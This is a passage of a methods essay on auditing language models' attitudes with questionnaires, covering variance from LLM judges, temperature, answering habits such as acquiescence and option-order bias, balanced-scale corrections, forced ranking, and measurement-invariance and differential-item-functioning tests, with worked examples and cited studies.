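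Judge choice won't always matter this much. When Messing had other panels score 24 of the safety items, judge choice accounted for 1.3 percent of the variance with one mixed panel and 3.7 percent with three open-weight models, but 40.6 percent with GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. So an auditor can't assume that stronger judges will agree more. The study also gives little information about how much the audited models' answers vary between runs, because each model answered each prompt once and the eight repeats covered only the judging. An auditor still has to rerun the audited model to measure that variation.

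The appendix contains a political case closer to an audit of authority. Four models wrote replies on five dimensions of ideology, and three judges rated 150 of the replies from 1 to 5. The choice of judge contributed 54.4 percent of the variance of the mean, and differences between replies contributed 26.9 percent. Wording mattered more than it had for safety, contributing 8.1 percent on its own and 9.3 percent in combination with the judge. In a second version, where the judges had to pick one of two replies, the choice of judge contributed 68.4 percent and the order of the replies 20.9 percent. The judges in that version were partly guessing, since another judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated 85 percent of the pairs as ties when Messing gave it that option.

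Messing then asked what a researcher would have reported after picking one judge, one wording and one temperature. MMLU needs no judge, so there the choice was among the models tested. Each task offered 45 such combinations. For each, Messing computed the usual standard error from the spread of the item scores, and a corrected one that included the other components. A 95 percent interval should contain the average over the full design (for MMLU, each model's own average) in 95 percent of cases.

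| Task | Usual standard error too small by | Coverage of usual interval | Coverage of corrected interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 57% | 93% | 93% |
| Safety | 43% | 80% | 93% |
| Ideology, rated 1 to 5 | 60% | 42% | 89% |
| Ideology, choice between two | 40% | 27% | 56% |

In the ideology ratings, more than half of the intervals that a careful researcher might have published would have missed. The correction doesn't fix the forced-choice results, because a wider interval can't make up for a question with no clear answer.

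NIST finds the usual interval too wide and Messing finds it too narrow, and both are right. The calculation includes variation between items, which is irrelevant to a claim about a fixed set of items. It also leaves out variation between wordings and judges, which matters for any claim that isn't limited to one particular judge and prompt.

More data makes the second problem worse. Messing used 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two chatbot replies is better, and measured how often judges' scores agreed with the votes. With one judge and one wording, the usual 95 percent interval covered the average over all judges and wordings 93 percent of the time at 100 matches, but only 79 percent at 2,000. Coverage fell because the interval narrowed around the result for that one judge and wording, which differed slightly from the overall average. Intervals from the full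 crossed design covered the average at least 95 percent of the time.

All these coverage figures use the panel's average as the truth. Averaging doesn't remove a bias that the judges share, and detecting one requires a comparison with human ratings. Messing made this comparison on 50 replies that nine people had rated for whether they favoured one country over another. Single combinations of judge, wording and temperature agreed with the human majority 76.3 percent of the time on average, and averaging over judges and temperatures raised this to 80.2 percent. The disagreement between combinations was more useful, because they matched the human majority every time on the third of replies where they varied least, but only 54.6 percent of the time on the third where they varied most. An auditor with a limited budget for human reading could start with the replies on which the judges disagree.

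Judges can differ by much more than they did on the safety benchmark. Lin (2026), in *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, built 880 raters from 11 open models by varying the prompt, how much of the interview the model saw and the scoring method. Each rater rated depression in 189 interviews. The choice of model explained 30.0 percent of the variance in scores, while stable differences between patients explained only 10.5 percent.

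Lin summarises this with a dependability coefficient, the share of variation in scores, from 0 to 1, that reflects real differences between patients. It was 0.11 for a score from one model, one wording, one answer format and one view of the conversation. Averaging over all 11 models, five wordings, three formats and both views raised it only to 0.55. Some of the models were small by current standards, including Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B. The larger models ranked patients better but were no better at getting the overall level right, which is what an offset measures.

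Lin's results are a particular warning for audits that count authoritarian replies. Raters' average overrating of symptoms explained 91 percent of the variation in how many patients they flagged as depressed. Typical versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B ranked patients almost equally well, yet Qwen would flag 24 out of 100 people and Mistral would flag 80. Lenient raters generally flagged everyone the strict raters did, plus others. If judges of authoritarian replies behave the same way, a rule like the one in *AuAu*, which requires all three judges to agree, gives roughly the strictest judge's count.

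Checking internal consistency wouldn't have exposed the bad raters either. Ratings of the eight symptoms had a high median internal consistency of 0.91, but consistency was almost unrelated to accuracy across raters (a correlation of 0.02). Agreement between differently worded versions of the same request predicted accuracy much better, with a correlation of 0.71.

Comparisons between models escape part of the problem. A judge that is equally harsh on everyone shifts all the models by the same amount, and the shift cancels. But a judge may also be harsher on one model than on another. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, works out the error for this case:

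error variance for comparing models = V(models × items)/k + V(models × judges)/J + V(models × items × judges)/(kJ) + V(runs)/(kJR)

Adding items does not reduce the second term. Anand estimated it from 350,000 judgments of 42 systems (14 models, each under three prompt set-ups). On questions from MT-Bench, a test of open-ended conversation, reliability with a single judge could not exceed 0.60 however many items were used, well below the customary minimum of 0.80. The 0.60 ceiling comes from a panel of nine judges that included a deliberately weak one and an outdated one. With the six current judges, the ceiling was 0.798, so the size of the problem depends heavily on which judges an auditor would consider using. Asking judges to choose between two replies nearly removed the term, but a system then won 8.6 percentage points more often when its reply came first.

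Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes an audit in which Claude graded how even-handedly several models treated opposing political requests. OpenAI's GPT-5 then regraded a subsample of 250 prompts. The results differed most for Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes gave credit for even-handedness when one of the two replies sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. The two graders also produced their scores by different technical methods, so the disagreement may not come entirely from their judgement.

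### Why temperature zero hides noise

Many auditors avoid run-to-run variation by setting the temperature to zero, so the model always picks the most probable next word. Suppose a model gives "agree" (4) a probability of 55 percent and "neutral" (3) a probability of 45 percent. Sampling from these probabilities gives an average score of 3.55. At temperature zero, the model answers 4 every time, so the variance between runs is zero.

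The model is still as split between the two answers as before. If a small change of wording reverses their probabilities, the typical score falls by 0.1, but the answer at temperature zero falls by a whole point. Variation that would have appeared between runs now appears only when the wording changes, so repeating the same prompt can't detect it. This variation can also be mistaken for offset. A model split this way on all six items would score 4 on each, and its measured offset would be 0.45 too high.

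Messing argues that when a model reasons before it answers, its first few words at temperature zero commit it to one line of reasoning, which may lead to a conclusion it would not typically reach otherwise.

When a developer discloses the probabilities behind an answer, an auditor can compute the average from them without repeated runs, as Kirgis did to get 3.55. This works when the model answers immediately with an option, but it doesn't measure the effect of wording.

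Setting the temperature to zero doesn't guarantee identical output. Haase and colleagues note that answers can still change because of how graphics processors split up calculations and how a provider groups requests. Messing cites a 2025 experiment in which such technical differences moved results by up to nine percentage points. Lin found that running one model from a compressed file with different software changed a median of 21 percent of screening decisions.

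Stored responses can hide how much a model's answers vary between runs. In Anand's study, 99.8 percent of the repeated judgments were at first exact copies, because the service that passed requests to the models had stored the first response and returned it again. The run component therefore came out as zero. Anand discovered the fault only because the logs recorded an identifier for every response.

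## Telling a stance from a habit of answering

An answering habit is a tendency to choose certain answers regardless of the question's content. Suppose a model leans towards agreeing with any statement by 0.4 points on a five-point scale. This offset will persist across repeated runs, and probably under most wordings of the instructions. More runs will narrow the confidence interval but won't remove the offset. To detect the habit, the auditor has to change something that should alter the answer in a known way, such as the direction of the statement.

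### The balanced-scale correction

Agreeing raises the authority score on an ordinary item and lowers it on a reverse-keyed one. Let t be the model's stance, meaning how far its attitude differs from the population's, and let h be how much more readily it agrees than people do. Then

average gap on ordinary items = t + h

average gap on reverse-keyed items = t − h

t is half the sum of the two averages, and h is half their difference. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, state the same correction for unflipped answers, so their half-difference gives the attitude and their half-sum gives the habit. They found that such habits explained most of the differences between 56 models on a personality test.

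In the six-item example, let items 2, 4 and 6 be the reverse-keyed ones.

| | Ordinary items | Reverse-keyed items | Stance (t) | Extra agreeing (h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −0.70 | −0.90 | −0.80 | +0.10 |
| Model B | +0.83 | −0.83 | 0 | +0.83 |

Model A still leans away from authority after the correction. Its extra agreement of 0.10 has a standard error of about 0.11 if the items are a sample, so it may be noise.

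Model B's item-specific error could come from harsh views on punishment and permissive views on obedience, but Model B could equally have no unusual views and say yes too often. Before the reverse-keyed items are flipped, its agreement with each of the six statements is 0.8 or 0.9 points higher than people's. The auditor can't tell from these data which explanation is right, because all the punishment items are ordinary and all the obedience items are reverse-keyed. The auditor needs both kinds of item on each topic to separate the two. For example, a model that is harsh on punishment would reject "Courts send too many people to prison", while a model that says yes too often would accept it.

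If a share q of the items is ordinary and the rest are reverse-keyed, the plain average of the gaps is t + (2q − 1)h, where t is the stance and h is the habit of agreeing. With equal numbers of ordinary and reverse-keyed items, the habit cancels. With four ordinary items and two reverse-keyed ones, a third of it remains. The original F-scale had no reverse-keyed items, so q is 1 and the average is t + h. An average gap of −0.7 could then mean a stance of −0.7 with no extra agreeing, or a stance of −1.5 with extra agreeing of 0.8. Adding more ordinary items or more runs can't separate the two, because every ordinary item gives the same sum.

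The correction assumes the habit shifts answers equally on both kinds of item. This assumption fails when a model already answers at the end of the scale and has no room to agree more. The correction also assumes that rejecting a reversed statement expresses the same attitude as endorsing an ordinary one, which Einwiller and colleagues doubt. Finally, h measures only how the model's habit differs from people's, so a value of zero means the model agrees as readily as people do.

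### Yes, no and the last option

Survey researchers estimate the human tendency to agree at around 10 percent. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models for it with nearly 38,000 question variants about legal texts. In the neutral version, a model chose between two options, such as "valid" and "void". Other versions asked either whether it agreed or whether it disagreed that the clause was valid. In English, the "agree" question produced 29 to 187 percent more rejections than the neutral choice. Four of the five models also answered "no" to the "disagree" question more often than they had picked the second option in the neutral version. Braun concluded that models tend to answer "no" whether it means agreeing or disagreeing, though he found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

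The comparison for the "disagree" question is doubtful, because answering "no" to it means accepting the first option. Braun's published counts allow a more direct check. A consistent model with no preference for either word would say "no" to exactly one of the two questions about each text, or 3,394 times across the 3,394 English texts. GPT-4o said "no" 3,453 times. The other four models said it between 2,374 and 2,712 times, so by this measure those four said "yes" too often. However, all five models rejected the first option more often in both yes/no versions than in the neutral one. They may have been disagreeing more, or the neutral question may have favoured that option by listing it first.

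Later evidence also goes against a universal habit of answering "no". In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), some models lean strongly towards "yes" and others towards "no". An auditor therefore has to measure the habit in each model rather than subtract a standard allowance for it.

The position of an option also affects the answer. An earlier study by the team behind *QSTN* (2025), a software tool for giving models questionnaires, found that all nine models tested chose an answer more often when it came last in the list than when it came first. For Llama-3.1-8B, the increase was more than 20-fold. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the answer options moved average answers by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, which would be 0.8 points on a five-point scale, as much as Model A's entire offset. The models in that test used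 a small base model with 3.5 billion parameters, and the effect is often weaker in larger models. But *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports that GPT-5 mini shifted by up to 23 percentage points towards the last option in yes/no questions, and by 16 points towards the first option when it restated its view openly.

If a questionnaire always lists "strongly agree" last, a tendency to choose the last option looks the same as a tendency to agree. Balanced items remove both from the stance, but h then contains their sum. Reversing the order of the answer options in half of the runs separates them.

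### Flipping one feature at a time

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, applied this idea to ten recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models, in 23 configurations with different amounts of reasoning. The questions covered twenty moral dilemmas, each a choice between following a moral rule and either breaking it or sacrificing someone for the greater good.

The basic tool is a pair of questions that pose the same decision and differ in one feature that shouldn't matter. For example, one question asks whether the model approves of the sacrifice and the other whether it opposes it. Let p₁ be the probability that the model supports the sacrifice when "yes" means support, and p₂ the probability when "no" means support. Then

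stance = p₁ + p₂ − 1

pull towards "yes" = p₁ − p₂

Stance and pull both run from −1 to +1. Suppose a model answers "no" 80 percent of the time to both "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?" Its stance is 0 and its pull is −0.6, a strong preference for the word "no". An auditor would report a firm objection after asking only the first question, or firm support after asking only the second.

Huang ran each pair twice, once with "yes" printed first and once with "no" first. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, the measured pull was −0.91 with "yes" first and works out to −0.49 with "no" first. Their average, −0.70, is the pull towards the word "no". Half their difference, −0.21, is the pull towards whichever option comes last. The −0.91 and the −0.70 were the largest pulls of their kind in the study, though only 43 percent of this model's planned comparison sets were complete. After a correction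 for testing many effects at once, 20 of the 23 configurations still had at least one pull of some kind.

A further test replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, and varied which label stood for which answer. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning had almost no pull towards either word (−0.03), but it had a pull of +0.42 towards the affirmative answer under any label. It tended to say it approved when asked whether it approved, and to say it opposed when asked whether it opposed. This resembles the tendency to agree too readily that survey researchers describe. However, when Huang swapped the whole question instead of only the verb, the pull shrank to between +0.07 and +0.13, too little to distinguish from zero, so the effect may depend on the verbs "approve" and "oppose" rather than reflect a general habit.

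Reasoning reduced the total pull in Sonnet 4.5 by 0.70. In Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning nearly eliminated the pull towards the last option but left the pull towards "no" in place.

Answering habits had the strongest effect on dilemmas where a model was nearly undecided, and no effect where it clearly favoured one side. This contradicts the assumption that a habit shifts every item equally, at least for yes/no questions. A model could seem free of such habits merely because the questionnaire contained few statements on which it was undecided.

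The models' stances were much steadier when the models answered on rating scales. Huang asked each model to rate both courses of action in 24 equivalent ways, varying the wording and the length and direction of the scale. On a scale from −1 to +1, a model's stance on a dilemma typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21 between these forms, while stances on different dilemmas varied by 1.35 to 1.98. Differences between repeated runs accounted for a median of only 9.8 percent of the variation between forms, so rerunning one form would have removed little of it.

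Free-text answers supported the same stances. Models stated their decisions in their own words, and two other models acted as judges and classified them. These classifications had a median correlation of 0.87 with the ratings, and the judges agreed on 99.3 percent of the replies they both scored. Their task was easier than the judging task in *AuAu* because they only had to recognise which of two actions the model had chosen, not how strongly it agreed with a statement.

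This is good evidence that the models rank the dilemmas consistently, but an offset depends on the average level. When Huang replaced the approve/oppose pairs with full questions about each course of action, the average stance rose from −0.24 to −0.02 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from −0.14 to +0.04 for Sonnet 4.5. The old and new stances on individual dilemmas still correlated at 0.79 and 0.75. Both models were running without reasoning and tended strongly to answer "no", so other models may do better. Still, both averages shifted by about a tenth of the scale's range, even though both versions of the questions balanced "yes" against "no", and a shift of that size would matter in many audits.

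### Habits that balancing leaves in place

Some models avoid the ends of the scale, which pulls every score towards the middle. Suppose this habit halves the distance between Model A's average score and 3. The score rises from 2.3 to 2.65 and the offset shrinks from −0.80 to −0.45, although the model's attitude is the same. Reverse-keyed items don't help, because flipping a score doesn't change its distance from the middle.

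*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) compares models with Europeans from different social groups and finds that Claude Opus 4.6 and Mistral Large favour middle answers. The study includes an artificial respondent that always answers in the exact middle. It has no opinions, but it appears closer to groups who avoid strong answers than to groups who give them. Someone auditing a model's stance on authority could report the same baseline. In the six-item example, always answering 3 gives an offset of −0.1.

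Comparing only whether a model agrees or disagrees avoids part of the problem. In *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), a study of political bias, one model chose milder options more often when instructed to be centrist, but it still agreed and disagreed with much the same statements. Its average score would have changed, while its count of agreements would have stayed about the same.

Socially desirable answers are harder to separate from a stance. A model that has learned to sound tolerant may reject a statement praising obedience and endorse one praising defiance, just as a model that really objects to authority would. As Meyer and colleagues point out for personality traits, desirable answering ends up in the estimate of the attitude, so a balanced questionnaire does not protect against it.

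Social scientists often use factorial surveys to try to reduce this habit in people. They describe a fictional person or situation, vary several attributes at random, and use regression to estimate how much each attribute changes respondents' ratings. Respondents can't easily tell which attribute the study is about. Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026), in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, ran four such experiments with about 500 people each and gave the same descriptions to 11 models.

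In one of them, respondents imagined being a landlord and rated on a five-point scale how likely they were to invite an applicant to a viewing. People rated trans women 0.21 points lower than men. Of the six models trained to follow instructions, four rated trans women 0.05 to 0.15 points higher and two showed practically no difference. But all six leaned towards stereotypes about gender identity when they answered ambiguous questions in another test, so their ratings alone are not enough to conclude that they don't share the human prejudice. In a third test, models continued texts about real people, and the continuations were more toxic for African Americans than for European Americans.

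Weeber and colleagues think that explicit words such as "trans" trigger favourable answers that models learned in training, so the method that makes people more candid doesn't work on models. They didn't test this mechanism directly, and the three tests measured similar but not identical attributes. None of the four experiments concerned authority. But the finding is a reason not to assume that a scene, such as Kirgis's about the girl who takes the car, gets a more candid answer than a direct statement.

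Refusals change a model's offset by removing items. If Model B declined to answer the three punishment items, its offset would fall from zero to −0.83. Only reverse-keyed items would be left, so the balanced-scale correction would no longer be possible. In Huang's study, refusals made up 4.3 percent of the answers and fell mostly on two dilemmas about a vet. Sonnet 4.6 refused at least 471 of 480 rating requests about these dilemmas with reasoning off or at low effort, but none with a fixed reasoning budget. Huang left both dilemmas out of the main comparison for every model. Scoring the refusals as neutral would have mixed them with real middle answers.

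### Forced ranking

An auditor can prevent many of these habits by making respondents rank statements against each other. Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, had 35 people and 12 models do this with 140 moral statements. The people sorted the statements into nine columns, from −4 (lowest priority) to +4 (highest), which had to hold 8, 12, 16, 20, 28, 20, 16, 12 and 8 statements. Each model ranked all 140 statements, and a program then cut its list into columns of the same sizes. Each model did this ten times at each of two temperatures, for a total of 240 sorts.

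Nobody can agree with everything in this format, or put everything in the middle, because the columns have fixed sizes. But the sizes are symmetrical, so every sort has an average of zero. Suppose a person would rate four statements 5, 4, 3 and 2, and a model would rate them 4, 3, 2 and 1. Their rankings would be identical, so the sort would hide the model's offset of −1. If all 140 statements concerned authority, the method could never find an offset. In a mixed set, a model might rank the statements about authority lower than people do. That would show that the model gives authority a lower priority than other values, but not that it approves of authority less.

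Ranking also didn't make the answers reliable. The average correlation between runs ranged from 0.47 for GPT-5.1 at temperature zero to 1.00 for two of the Qwen3 models. A program that always returned the same arbitrary list would also score 1.00, so a perfect score is not necessarily a good sign. Zheng and colleagues summarised the people's sorts as three typical viewpoints and compared each model's average sort with the closest one. The median correlation was 0.14 and the highest was 0.33. They also paraphrased the prompt for GPT-5.1. Its average rankings under the two wordings correlated at only 0.10 at temperature zero and 0.30 at temperature 0.7, though with just three runs per wording.

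Ranking alone doesn't prevent desirable answers either, because a model can put the most respectable statements at the top. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) addresses this by pairing personality statements that sound equally good. Two language models rated how desirable each statement sounds, and the two statements in each of the 30 chosen pairs differ by at most 0.18 points on a nine-point scale. Nine models then played invented characters, once with instructions to answer honestly and once with instructions to make the best possible impression. Their answers changed a lot on ordinary rating scales and much less on the matched pairs. This measures how far a model can still move towards desirable answers, so a model that already gave them when told to be honest would show little change on either format.

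Counting which statement wins in each pair loses the overall level, as ranking does. Okada and colleagues recover it with item response theory, which models how an underlying attitude produces each answer. In simplified form, a statement's appeal is aθ, where θ is the respondent's attitude and a is how strongly the statement depends on it (negative for reverse-keyed statements). The choice between a left and a right statement about the same attitude then depends on

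(a_right − a_left)θ

If both statements favour authority equally strongly, the difference is zero and the choice contains no information about θ. Pairing a statement for authority with one against it solves this, and an auditor who also had people's answers to the same pairs could estimate an offset. However, it is difficult to find opposite statements about authority that sound equally respectable to the model.

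## Testing whether the questions mean the same to people and models

People who agree that obedience is among the most important virtues for children also tend to favour tough sentencing and dislike protest, which is why psychologists count agreement as evidence of an attitude to authority. A language model might agree with the statement because its training data contained many parenting guides, and its answers about sentencing or protest might be unrelated. Correcting for answering habits doesn't settle whether the statement measures the same attitude in the model as in people.

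Psychologists have the same doubt when they compare countries or speakers of different languages, and have developed statistical tests for it. These tests are good at finding individual questions that work differently in two groups, but they can't establish that the average gap between the groups is a difference in attitude. They also require a kind of data that a single language model doesn't supply.

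### How an attitude becomes an answer

The tests use a factor model, which treats each answer as the result of an attitude that nobody can observe directly. For item i,

answerᵢ = νᵢ + λᵢθ + εᵢ

Here θ is the respondent's attitude to authority, with zero set at the population's average. The intercept νᵢ is the expected answer of someone with that average attitude, so the human intercepts in the six-item example are the human means, which are 3.6 for item 1, 3.2 for item 2 and so on. The loading λᵢ is how many points the answer rises when the attitude rises by one unit. The error εᵢ contains noise and anything peculiar to this respondent's view of this item.

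Researchers estimate the loadings from how answers correlate across many people. If people who score high on item 1 also score high on the other five, item 1 gets a high loading.

Measurement invariance means that these relations are the same in two groups, so respondents with the same attitude have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. It has several levels, and each adds a requirement to the one above it in the table.

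| Level | What must be equal | What a researcher may then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which attitude | Only whether the items form the same scales |
| Metric | Loadings | How widely the attitude varies and, by convention, how it relates to other traits |
| Scalar | Intercepts | Average attitudes |
| Strict | Error variances | Average raw answers, when the scale has only a few options |

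An audit's main result is usually an average of raw answers on a scale with five or so options, which puts it in the last row. *Does strict invariance matter?* (Tse, Lai and Zhang, 2023) shows that scalar invariance is enough for comparing raw averages only if the answers are continuous. With a few ordered options, the amount of random error affects how often an answer lands in the next option, so two groups with the same attitude, loadings and intercepts can still have different averages. There is no reason to expect the error in a model's answers to match the error in people's.

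To test a level, the researcher fits the factor model to both groups twice, once with the relevant numbers free to differ and once with them forced to be equal. Forcing them to be equal always worsens the fit. A chi-squared test shows whether the fit worsens by more than chance would explain, but in large samples even trivial differences are enough to fail it. Many researchers therefore look at the comparative fit index (CFI), which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much better the factor model reproduces the data than a model in which no two items are related. A common rule is to accept the stricter version if the CFI falls by no more than 0.01. Scalar invariance rarely holds across many groups, and researchers then often let a few intercepts differ and rely on the rest, which is called partial invariance.

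If the model and the population differ only in attitude, the gap on each item is that difference times the item's loading, so items with higher loadings have larger gaps. Model A's six gaps, which run from −0.5 to −1.2, would fit an attitude difference of exactly −1, with no item-specific error in the psychological sense, if the loadings were 1.0, 0.7, 0.5, 1.2, 0.6 and 0.8. An auditor who has individual people's answers, not just the item means, can estimate the human loadings and check whether they match these values. A difference in attitude alone can't explain Model B's gaps, because they have opposite signs and every item has a positive loading once the reverse-keyed ones are flipped.

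### Finding single items that work differently

Differential item functioning (DIF) is a failure of invariance on one item, in which members of two groups with the same attitude (θ) answer it differently. Suppose people with a low, average and high θ agree with a statement 20, 50 and 80 percent of the time. If models with the same attitudes agreed 10, 31 and 64 percent of the time, their odds of agreeing would be about 55 percent lower at every level, which is uniform DIF. If the models instead agreed 5 percent of the time at every level, the DIF would be non-uniform, because the gap between models and people would widen as θ rose. A model trained always to oppose the death penalty would produce this second pattern on an item about it.

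Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, a review of the methods, write both cases in terms of the log odds of agreeing. If these are aθ + d in the first group and (a + γ)θ + d + δ in the second, the groups differ by

δ + γθ

DIF is uniform when γ is zero and δ is not, and non-uniform when γ is not zero. In the factor model, δ corresponds to a difference in intercepts and γ to a difference in loadings.

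The oldest common test, Mantel–Haenszel, sorts respondents into bands by total score, compares the two groups' odds of agreeing within each band, and pools the results. It works best for uniform DIF. Logistic regression can detect both uniform and non-uniform DIF. The researcher predicts the answer from the total score, the group, and the product of the two. An effect of group is evidence of uniform DIF, and an effect of the product is evidence of non-uniform DIF. Other methods estimate θ with a full statistical model instead of using the total score, and test whether an item's parameters have to differ between the groups. SIBTEST can also test several items together, which would suit a case like Model B's, where all three punishment items go in the same direction.

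All of these methods need a way to decide whether two respondents have the same attitude. Wallin and Huang point out that the simpler tests use the total score for this, so the items in it have to be sound. If half of them work differently for models, the matching is wrong and the test may flag the wrong items. Researchers try to fix this by removing flagged items from the score and testing again, but that succeeds only if the remaining items work the same way in both groups.

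### Why the tests cannot certify an offset

Items that a researcher uses to put two groups on one scale are anchor items. To see how much depends on them, let all six loadings equal 1. The typical gap on item i is then

gᵢ = α + δᵢ

where α is the difference in attitude between the model and the population, and δᵢ is the difference in the item's intercept. Now add any number c to α and subtract it from every δᵢ. The gaps stay exactly as they were. A model that is truly milder about authority by 0.8 points and a model that has the public's attitude but answers every such question 0.8 points lower give identical data. If the loadings are unequal, the same thing happens when each intercept shifts in proportion to its loading.

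Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) state in *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* that, with three or more yes/no items, the data determine everything except this shift. The shift remains undetermined even if both groups are infinitely large.

Using an item as an anchor means assuming that it works the same way in both groups, which fixes its δᵢ at zero. The table shows Model A under four different assumptions, and the last six columns give the intercept differences that each one implies.

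| Assumption | Difference in attitude | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items 1 and 4 are sound on average | −1.10 | +0.10 | +0.40 | +0.60 | −0.10 | +0.50 | +0.30 |
| Items 3 and 5 are sound on average | −0.55 | −0.45 | −0.15 | +0.05 | −0.65 | −0.05 | −0.25 |
| All six are sound on average | −0.80 | −0.20 | +0.10 | +0.30 | −0.40 | +0.20 | 0 |
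| Model and public share one attitude | 0 | −1.00 | −0.70 | −0.50 | −1.20 | −0.60 | −0.80 |

Every row fits the answers equally well. The average gap is −0.8 in each row, but the share of it that reflects attitude differs. An auditor who anchors on items 1 and 4 would report a lean twice as large as one who anchors on items 3 and 5, and each would conclude that the other's anchors were biased.

Some comparisons don't depend on the anchor. Item 4's intercept difference is 0.2 below item 1's in all four rows, because adding a constant to both leaves the distance between them unchanged. A test of item pairs can therefore show that two items work differently relative to each other, but not which one is biased. Even if all the pairs agreed, every item could still have the same bias. The tests can therefore detect item-specific error, but passing them is no evidence that an offset reflects attitude.

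Methods that choose anchors from the data also need an assumption, and most assume, openly or not, that only a minority of items are faulty. With equal loadings, the median gap across items is then taken as the difference in attitude. Wallin and Huang give an example with five items, of which three work alike in both groups and two are off by 0.6 and 0.8. The median gap is zero, so the rule recovers the right scale. Anchoring on the item that is off by 0.8 would make the three unbiased items look biased by −0.8. Chen and colleagues prove that, with equal loadings, their version of the rule works whenever more than half of the items are free of DIF.

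For Model A, any value between −0.8 and −0.7 satisfies the median rule equally well, so the rule gives nearly the same result as the plain average. For Model B, any value from −0.8 to +0.8 satisfies the rule equally well.

The assumption that most items are sound is reasonable for school exams, where experts have reviewed the questions and expect to find only a few bad ones, but it is much less safe for a language model. If training has taught a model to distance itself from statements that sound authoritarian, it will have biased the model's answers to most items on the questionnaire in the same direction. An auditor using the median rule would then mistake the effect of training on questionnaire answers for the model's attitude.

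### Evidence from outside the questionnaire

An auditor therefore needs some reason, apart from the answers themselves, to believe that an item works the same way in people and in the model. A developer's records might provide one. If they showed that training had targeted answers about capital punishment and protest but nothing resembling the items on school discipline, the school discipline items would be better anchors, provided the auditor chose them before looking at the gaps between human and model answers.

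The balanced-scale correction also relies on outside knowledge. It can remove a habit of agreeing because, once the scores on reverse-worded items are flipped, that habit doesn't shift all the scores in the same direction. A habit of giving respectable answers may shift them all the same way, and then the correction can't separate it from the attitude.

Comparing behaviour might give stronger evidence of whether the offset reflects attitude. Model A averages 2.3 on the six items and the public averages 3.1. Suppose an auditor gave the model and a sample of people the same set of decisions, such as whether to report a colleague who ignored a manager's order. If the model's decisions matched those of people who average 2.3, that would be a reason to read the offset as attitude. The offset would look more like a peculiarity of how the model fills in questionnaires if its decisions matched those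 of people who average 3.1. Jung and colleagues found that questionnaire scores poorly predicted models' behaviour, which suggests that this second outcome is a real possibility. The comparison also assumes that the decisions mean the same to the model as to people.

*A Causal Framework for the Comparability of Latent Variables* (2024) notes that psychology researchers rarely test invariance. It argues that one likely reason is that the standard comparison of factor models doesn't show why invariance fails. An auditor with access to a model's saved versions could look for a cause directly by giving the questionnaire and the decisions to versions from before and after a suspected training stage. If that stage lowered the questionnaire scores but left the decisions unchanged, it would have shifted the intercepts.

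### One model is not a sample

In an audit, the two groups of respondents in the derivation above are thousands of people and a single model. The model has only one attitude, so the auditor can't correlate answers across different attitudes to estimate its loadings, and sees only the sum νᵢ + λᵢθ for each item. Even an auditor who borrows the human loadings has only six typical gaps from which to estimate seven unknowns: six intercept differences and one difference in attitude.

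More runs don't help, because the attitude does not change between them. Answers from the same run may still correlate if the model fills in the whole questionnaire in one conversation and keeps its answers consistent with its first ones. But loadings from such data would describe consistency within a conversation.

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, ran into this problem early, with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. They used a 60-item questionnaire whose items sort into five personality traits in human samples. When they gave a model the questionnaire repeatedly, its answers varied too little for a factor analysis, even at higher temperatures. They got more variation by fixing the first answer at each of the five options and letting the model continue, and separately by telling it to answer as one of 100 invented characters.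 No model's answers sorted cleanly into the five traits with either method. GPT-4 came closest, with some separation between ordinary and reverse-keyed items. All three models are out of date, but the lack of variation comes from asking one respondent repeatedly, however capable the model is.

The same study includes a test that works with a single respondent. Instead of estimating the model's loadings, the researcher checks whether its pattern of answers would be unusual for a person. Sühr and colleagues had answers from 1,015,342 people to a different, 50-item questionnaire. For each person and each model, they subtracted the average flipped score on reverse-keyed items from the average score on ordinary ones. This difference measures the tendency to agree, and people average close to zero on it. GPT-4 scored 0.6, higher than 89 percent of people but within the human range. GPT-3.5 and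 Llama 2 scored 1.5, which would be very rare in a person (p below 0.005). An auditor could do the same with the item deviations on an authority questionnaire if individual people's answers were available. A model that passed would have a pattern of answers like some person's, but a uniform shift could still account for its average.

### Personas in place of people

Personas produce the variation that factor analysis needs, but they change what it measures. If a model answers as a strict colonel and then as an easy-going art teacher, the loadings describe the model's representation of how such people's attitudes correlate. If the model had learned the human pattern from its training data, these loadings would match human ones regardless of how it answers without a persona.

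*Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) is the most thorough attempt so far. The study started with 263 Lithuanian employees who had filled in questionnaires on attitudes to change, engagement at work and job performance. For 100 of them, 37 models received a profile with details such as age, education, role and length of service, then answered the 68 items as that person. None of the questionnaires concerned authority, but someone auditing a model's stance on authority might copy the method.

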